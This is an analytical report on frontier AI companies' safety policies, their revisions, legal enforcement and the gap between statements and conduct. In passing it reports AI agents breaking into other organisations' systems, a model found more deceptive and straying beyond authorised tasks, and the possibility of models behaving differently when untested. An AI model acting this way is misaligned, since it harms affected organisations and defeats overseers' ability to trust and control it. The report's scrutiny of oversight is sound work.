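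All three cover at least some internal use. The stricter rules for Google that iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* described in 2025 were therefore part of a wider change. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that its most capable reinforcement learning runs must now use monitoring that samples every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing cost.

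OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on rivals start from opposite defaults. OpenAI requires safeguards unless a rival's release has changed the situation. Even then, it may relax them only if it confirms the change, announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic commits to delay only when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. In the second case, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

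A close race with one careless competitor falls into neither category, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Even if every competitor were careful, Anthropic might not have the evidence to know it, and each additional competitor makes complete evidence less likely. Independent inspection of rivals could provide that evidence, which could make Anthropic's commitment much stronger even if its wording stayed the same.

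Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it goes ahead mainly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway. It must publicly explain how its risks compare with theirs, and both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

Checks on compliance remain largely internal. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. Reviewers' freedom also varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this METR review, though it did neither. METR's later assessment of AI-accelerated research had better publication terms, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the protocols for its new assessors include dispute resolution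 and conflict-of-interest disclosures. Google added a governance section to its framework in April, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds little external accountability.

### How the promise to stop changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Later versions changed both the commitment and its trigger.

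| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise stayed, but a written case that models were far from a threshold replaced fixed tests. The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but prompted more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards |
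| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise stayed, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The promise stayed, but the required security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay commitments that depend on competitors replaced the general promise |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other situations too |
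| 3.2, April 2026 | No change to the promise; the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | No change to the promise; Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No change to the promise; Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI-accelerated research |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made by far the largest change. Before it, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

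OpenAI changed its commitments substantially in a single revision. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. The 2025 version rates a model's capability instead, so OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards are good enough.

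Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium risk. The change is real but smaller than it sounds, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have counted as medium risk under the old system. Letting OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival's behaviour was a clearer weakening. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

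### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model or company has crossed a line. There are two ways to meet it. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires all of the following:

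1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the old rate.
2. The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff or chips.
4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

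In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold a year. Fitting two years of that progress into one would mean 81-fold growth.

The second condition matters because AI could double the progress people would have made alone, yet progress could still be no faster than before. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year, but ideas became so hard to find that people alone could now manage only five. If AI kept the rate at 10, it would have doubled what people could achieve alone, but progress would not have sped up. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not meet the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

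The choice of baseline also affects the result. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the earlier average of about 15. But the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier period, not the average. If three generations of models had once improved at a hypothetical 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6. Estimates also change as new models arrive. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 times with a Haiku model, before data on unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

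The table shows how judgements changed. Most are given as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's share-sale filings.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public Risk Report | Leading indicators suggest an acceleration of less than two times |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in an amended filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
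| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a second amended filing | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

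METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, which is too close to two for the difference to be meaningful given the uncertainty. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a company can be near the threshold without its current models being very dangerous.

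The last two judgements in the table are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after a company has done the research behind them. Waiting for proof of a doubling could therefore mean acting months late, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders have much less chance of checking an expectation. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic expects to speed up progress, or by how much. The policy also sets no time limit, so under a literal reading, a company that confidently expected a doubling in five years would meet the threshold today.

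Companies also differ in how they treat a model that may have crossed a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold but treated it as below. Treating an uncertain case as a crossing is safer when the harm would be irreversible, but it also produces more false alarms.

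Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not by itself require a halt, and the delay commitments apply only in the two competitive situations. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from both people and models, to run ambitious security research, and to examine its models more systematically for misalignment. It recommends much more for the industry, such as safeguards against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic based its decision on future models, it is unclear whether meeting the threshold has made a review compulsory yet.

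An outside review by METR found weaknesses in the reasoning of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is now the more pressing concern.

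### What the law can enforce

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and follow it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
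- send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework but allows it to change that framework. A developer that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law does not set a capability level at which development must stop.

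It may not cover every promise in a company's better-known safety policy either. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. If a promise to pause appears only in the voluntary policy, a company that breaks it would not necessarily breach its legal duty to follow the compliance document. Falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still be illegal.

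The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, which requires them to write a safety framework, report on their models to the EU's AI Office, and proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. This last requirement comes closer to a legal duty to stop than anything in SB 53, but each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

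The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion could be fined almost $2 billion, so breaking the European rules could cost it far more than breaking California's.

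### Whether amendable rules are worth having

Companies wrote their first policies before dangerous models existed, and some of their guesses were poor. Anthropic decided in 2024 that early forms of autonomous replication did not justify stronger safeguards. It also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. OpenAI concluded that a framework written mostly in 2023 no longer suited its systems. Rigid rules would have forced both companies to spend effort on the wrong problems, and might have discouraged other developers from adopting policies at all.

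Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The argument is reasonable, but any leading company could use it, including one that has exaggerated how careless its rivals are. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

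In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not. In his view, safety policies show how companies think about risk but do not reliably restrict what they do. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter, because a commitment has little value if companies keep it only when they would have acted that way anyway.

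Anthropic's record partly supports both sides. Anthropic narrowed its research threshold four months before announcing that its research had met the threshold, but it published a sensible reason for the change and did not use the narrower wording to avoid the announcement. By then, however, meeting the threshold had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had before February, when the company still promised to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

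A company could make its safety rules harder to weaken and still be able to correct mistakes in them. Anthropic's board only has to consult the trust about amendments, and the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could instead give the trust a veto over any weakening, or announce changes several months ahead and apply them only to models it has not yet started training. Either rule would make it much harder to lower a standard just as a model was about to fail it.

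## How statements, policies and releases compare

Developers amend their safety policies so often that critics can easily accuse a company of breaking a rule it had already dropped. A fair comparison needs the statement's exact wording and date, the written rule in force at the time, and evidence of what the company then did. A mismatch between these may be a breach, a changed policy, a vague promise or a missed forecast.

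Under Anthropic's old promise to pause, training past a capability threshold without adequate safeguards in January 2026 would have broken the company's policy. The same conduct in March would not have, because version 3.0 of the policy had replaced the promise in February. A pledge to be careful is too vague to break outright. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 was wrong, but it broke no commitment because it was only a forecast.

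These categories only show whether a company kept its word. A company that drops an important safeguard can do more harm than one that breaks a minor rule, even if it properly announces the change.

### OpenAI's promises of 2023

OpenAI's 2023 post on AGI argued that developers like itself should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", but promised only to give more detail later that year. OpenAI gave that detail in December in its first Preparedness Framework, which called for qualified outsiders to audit its test results as often as an internal safety group or the company's leaders chose. The looser 2025 version calls for outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

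The original promise was weak, and OpenAI has partly kept it. Outsiders have tested many of its leading models before launch, including GPT-4, which came out less than three weeks after the post. But these testers report only what a model did in a limited trial, while an auditor would also check whether the company followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. In November 2026, almost four years after the post, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, an arrangement closer to an audit.

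OpenAI clearly changed its policy on capping investors' returns. In 2023 it said the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders, and gave investors ordinary shares without a cap. It had explained that May, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That may be why OpenAI wanted simpler terms for investors, but it does not address the original concern, because competition gives a company more reason to take risks.

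OpenAI nearly gave up nonprofit control as well. Under a plan from December 2024, the nonprofit would have held shares without controlling the business. The company dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. OpenAI therefore kept the core of this promise. But the 2023 post also said that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary shares.

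The promise of growing caution is the hardest to test because it came with no measure or deadline. OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to AGI, and that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. It did become more cautious in 2026, when it paused training and added monitoring, but mostly after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

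The post also cited a clause in OpenAI's charter about helping other developers with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a careful, value-aligned rival with a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Forecasts are now short enough that this condition is no longer remote. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it could keep racing without clearly breaking the clause.

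### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Critics often cite OpenAI's lobbying in Europe as evidence of hypocrisy. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to set up an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents showing that the company had pressed European officials to soften their draft law. OpenAI did not want general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 to count automatically as high-risk, a category that carries strict duties. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included several changes OpenAI had suggested.

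The dates weaken the charge, because OpenAI sent its main paper to officials in September 2022, months before the AGI post and Altman's testimony. Neither the post nor the testimony promised support for the European law. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it shared the law's aims. It is also consistent to want licences for far more powerful future systems and lighter rules for GPT-3.

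Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to defend. Within days of his Senate testimony, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the law, then said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI broke no promise, but its general support for regulation did not predict how it would respond to a specific law covering its own products.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence of growing caution at OpenAI is its decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

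Cancelling a launch is expensive when rivals release new models every few months, so OpenAI did more than make a statement. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers would love but that failed a safety standard.

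GPT-6.2 may have arrived quickly because OpenAI fixed the faults, finished a different model that never had them, changed the tests, or accepted a narrow pass. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI set before running them.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but its published statements were narrower. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Anthropic did not promise in either statement that its future models would stay behind its rivals'.

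Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away from a private conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. In March 2024 the company launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals, including GPT-4, on most common benchmarks. The conversation was not recorded, so nobody can compare the launch with Amodei's exact words. But in 2023 Anthropic had told potential investors, in a pitch document reported by TechCrunch, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. Investors and safety supporters could easily have formed different ideas of the company's plans.

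Anthropic now defends being ahead of its rivals. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's safety practices spread to its rivals. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works better when a company is in the lead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

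Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead draws rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence its rivals from second place. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share-sale prospectus, he finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. This is a plan to push the frontier, whatever early supporters heard. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails.

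### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, and Brinsa compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

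Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at two. This threshold was already in force, since Anthropic (2026) dates version 3.4 of the policy to 8 July. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the private report's leading indicators, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If a patient's test result is 1.97, with a wide margin of error, and the danger level is 2, a doctor's statement that it is "not yet at the danger level" may be accurate, but the patient would want to know how close it was.

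The public sentence was therefore misleadingly confident, but it was not clearly false, and METR still agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also volunteered plenty of bad news in the same document. According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, was grateful that Anthropic published so much alarming information when it did not have to.

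Anthropic responded after METR published its findings in November. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. That is a fair description of the private report, and the public version should have conveyed the same uncertainty.

### The threshold in the share-sale filings

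Zinner compares investor documents in which Anthropic revised its public position twice in just over two weeks. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. By 10 November, it had admitted to missing an acceleration in the past, announced it had met the threshold, and removed the sentence about current models.

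New evidence can explain some of this. METR published its assessment on 5 November, but Anthropic must have seen the findings earlier, because it reviewed the text for redactions. A safety policy ought to allow judgements to change after an outside assessment.

The way Anthropic made the announcement is easier to criticise, because most people affected by faster AI progress do not read amended securities filings. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although the company had promised to publish more about acceleration soon. The clearest statement may have appeared in the prospectus because companies can be sued for misleading investors there.

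### A call to slow down, then a record-breaking model

"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026. The heads of several other leading AI companies backed the call within two days, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

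The commitments in the essay were narrower than its most quoted sentence suggests, so this is less of a contradiction than it looks. Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, and Amodei left limits on progress to agreements among companies and governments. Most of the work on Fable 5.2 had also probably happened before the essay, so holding back the finished model would have done little to slow progress.

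The development of Anthropic's next model is a better test. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier".

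| Measure | Amodei's proposal for the law | Anthropic's voluntary version |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days |
| Embedded evaluators | Required at frontier companies | METR staff since October |
| Power to block dangerous training | Government | Anthropic's own leaders |

The voluntary six-week wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone. Competition can justify the difference. A factory owner may sincerely support a strict pollution law but install only cheaper filters until competitors have to comply too. Amodei similarly calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

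Still, the wait is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. The pretraining delay could be a much larger one, but Anthropic had not published the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm that it lost six weeks. Protecting the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that accepting evaluators was the only step Anthropic would take alone to pace itself. Anthropic's November measures went somewhat further, but fell far short of the slowdown Amodei called for.

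### The leaked bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a draft federal law, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft sets a high bar for stopping a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the model must pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The requirement that the threat be imminent matters as much as the numbers, because a model that made it much easier to design a pandemic virus could be extremely dangerous long before anyone could show that an attack was imminent.

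Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies several other weaknesses:

- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or to outside evaluators' findings.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
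- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The law would override state rules on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim praised the draft's rules on company security, escaped models and automated research, but considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Semafor's report on the reaction (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*) described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

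Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft turned proposals that Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that it did not include everything the company wanted because some ideas, such as pacing, were too new. He also admitted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

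This explains why the draft had no waiting period for new models, but not why the court should consider only the harms of blocking a model. Mowshowitz adds that by circulating a bill, a company shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

The draft conflicts with the position Amodei took in public six weeks later, when he wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that the government should be able to block dangerous training. Anthropic did not break a promise, because the draft was not one. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position, or its lobbyists had asked for less than its chief executive wanted. The next text Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence of its position.

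### Google DeepMind's safety reports

The main dispute about Google DeepMind is about when it publishes its reports. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports describing safety tests and dangerous capabilities for all significant new public releases covered by the commitments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a report. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later, and experts complained that the card left out important results.

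Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. The distinction is real, since an experimental product may change before its full launch. But paying customers could already use the model, free users got access within days, and people can misuse a model even if its developer labels it experimental. Publishing a report weeks after such a wide release conflicts with the purpose of the promise, and arguably with its wording.

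In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a second set of promises, made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. This accusation is harder to prove, because companies promised transparency in Seoul without a deadline for reports on individual models, and they may withhold some sensitive information.

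OpenAI used a similar defence in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not at the frontier. When a promise covers "significant" models, each developer can decide which of its models qualify.

Google published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the card lists both of Google's critical levels for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 31% chance that Google will report reaching one before the end of 2027. Outsiders can check a published "not reached" against later evidence, but it does not show how close the model came to either level.

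### What systematic audits found

Case studies can exaggerate a problem, because people write about the worst examples. Some researchers have instead scored every company against the same list.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public conduct of all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments, using a detailed scoring guide based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

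The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. It may also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Scoring disclosures probably helped OpenAI, which publishes a lot about its safety work. The study is therefore better evidence of how much companies let outsiders verify than of how safely they behave.

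The Seoul commitments required companies to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make the company pause development.

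These scores measure written policies, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignores, and a careful company that wrote little down would score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers both policies and conduct. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models with independent experts. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced.

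The institute is not a neutral organiser, because it campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, but the panel decides the grades. All of these scores predate the incidents and policy changes of 2026. In all of them, even the top scorers fall well short of the standards that outside experts would set, and the gap is largest where a failure could do the most damage.

### Why words and conduct diverge

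**Competition** explains the end of OpenAI's profit cap best, because the company gave it as the reason. It also explains why Anthropic supports a longer waiting period for everyone than it accepts when acting alone. If competition is the real cause, these companies should become more careful once a law binds their rivals too. Competition would be a weaker excuse for a company that kept lobbying against effective rules for everyone.

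New evidence should sometimes make companies stricter and sometimes more relaxed. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic changed its judgement about the research threshold within weeks. But if a company's new evidence always justified the cheaper option, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that its decisions had another cause.

Vague wording accounts for many apparent contradictions. Nobody can show that OpenAI failed to become "increasingly cautious", or that an experimental Gemini release was "significant". Amodei's "we must slow the pace" didn't specify whether "we" meant Anthropic or the whole industry. A company may choose vague words honestly, because it doesn't know what it will need to do, but they also protect it from later accusations of inconsistency.

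Insincerity is harder to prove, since someone has to show that the speaker did not mean the statement when making it. Of these cases, the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report comes closest to showing this, but carelessness or excessive optimism could also explain the wording.

Expensive decisions are some evidence of sincerity, so the GPT-6.1 cancellation and Anthropic's training delay are stronger evidence than essays, though not conclusive. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that circumstances outsiders cannot see may leave it no choice. A delay that looks like a sacrifice could also be the result of a chip shortage.

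### What embedded evaluators can check

In September, Amodei acknowledged a weakness of company reports when he said that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators can look for what a report leaves out.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which was not enough to support the report's conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so even a limited review could improve what the company published.

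In their October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". For the assessment of AI-accelerated research, METR had interviews and internal data but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* describes a newer arrangement in which six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

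Such access would make several of the claims above much easier to test.

| Company's claim | Evidence inside the company | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It waited 14 days before using a new model in research | Records of who used the model and when | Whether an almost identical earlier version did the same work |
| It delayed training by six weeks for safety | Schedules and messages from before the decision | Whether a shortage of chips would have delayed it anyway |
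| Its progress has not doubled | Scores of released and unreleased models | Which earlier period is the right baseline |
| It expects to cross a threshold soon | Internal forecasts and the reasons for them | Whether the forecasts are right |
| A new model is safe to release | Full test results, including failed tests | Whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it |

A company could withhold evidence from evaluators, who might not know what to ask for. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests. A small team also cannot follow thousands of employees and vast numbers of AI agents. If it checked a random 1% of agent runs, it would probably notice a common fault, but it would have only a 1% chance of checking any given run in which an agent did something disastrous.

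Evaluators also cannot stop a training run or a release, and the company can ignore any warning they publish. OpenAI's embedded assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry, but the recommendation does not oblige any company to admit evaluators.

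An evaluator who sees all the evidence may still be unable to show the public why its conclusion is right. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Protecting commercial secrets does not require this reliance, because a second evaluator or a government agency could read the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals.
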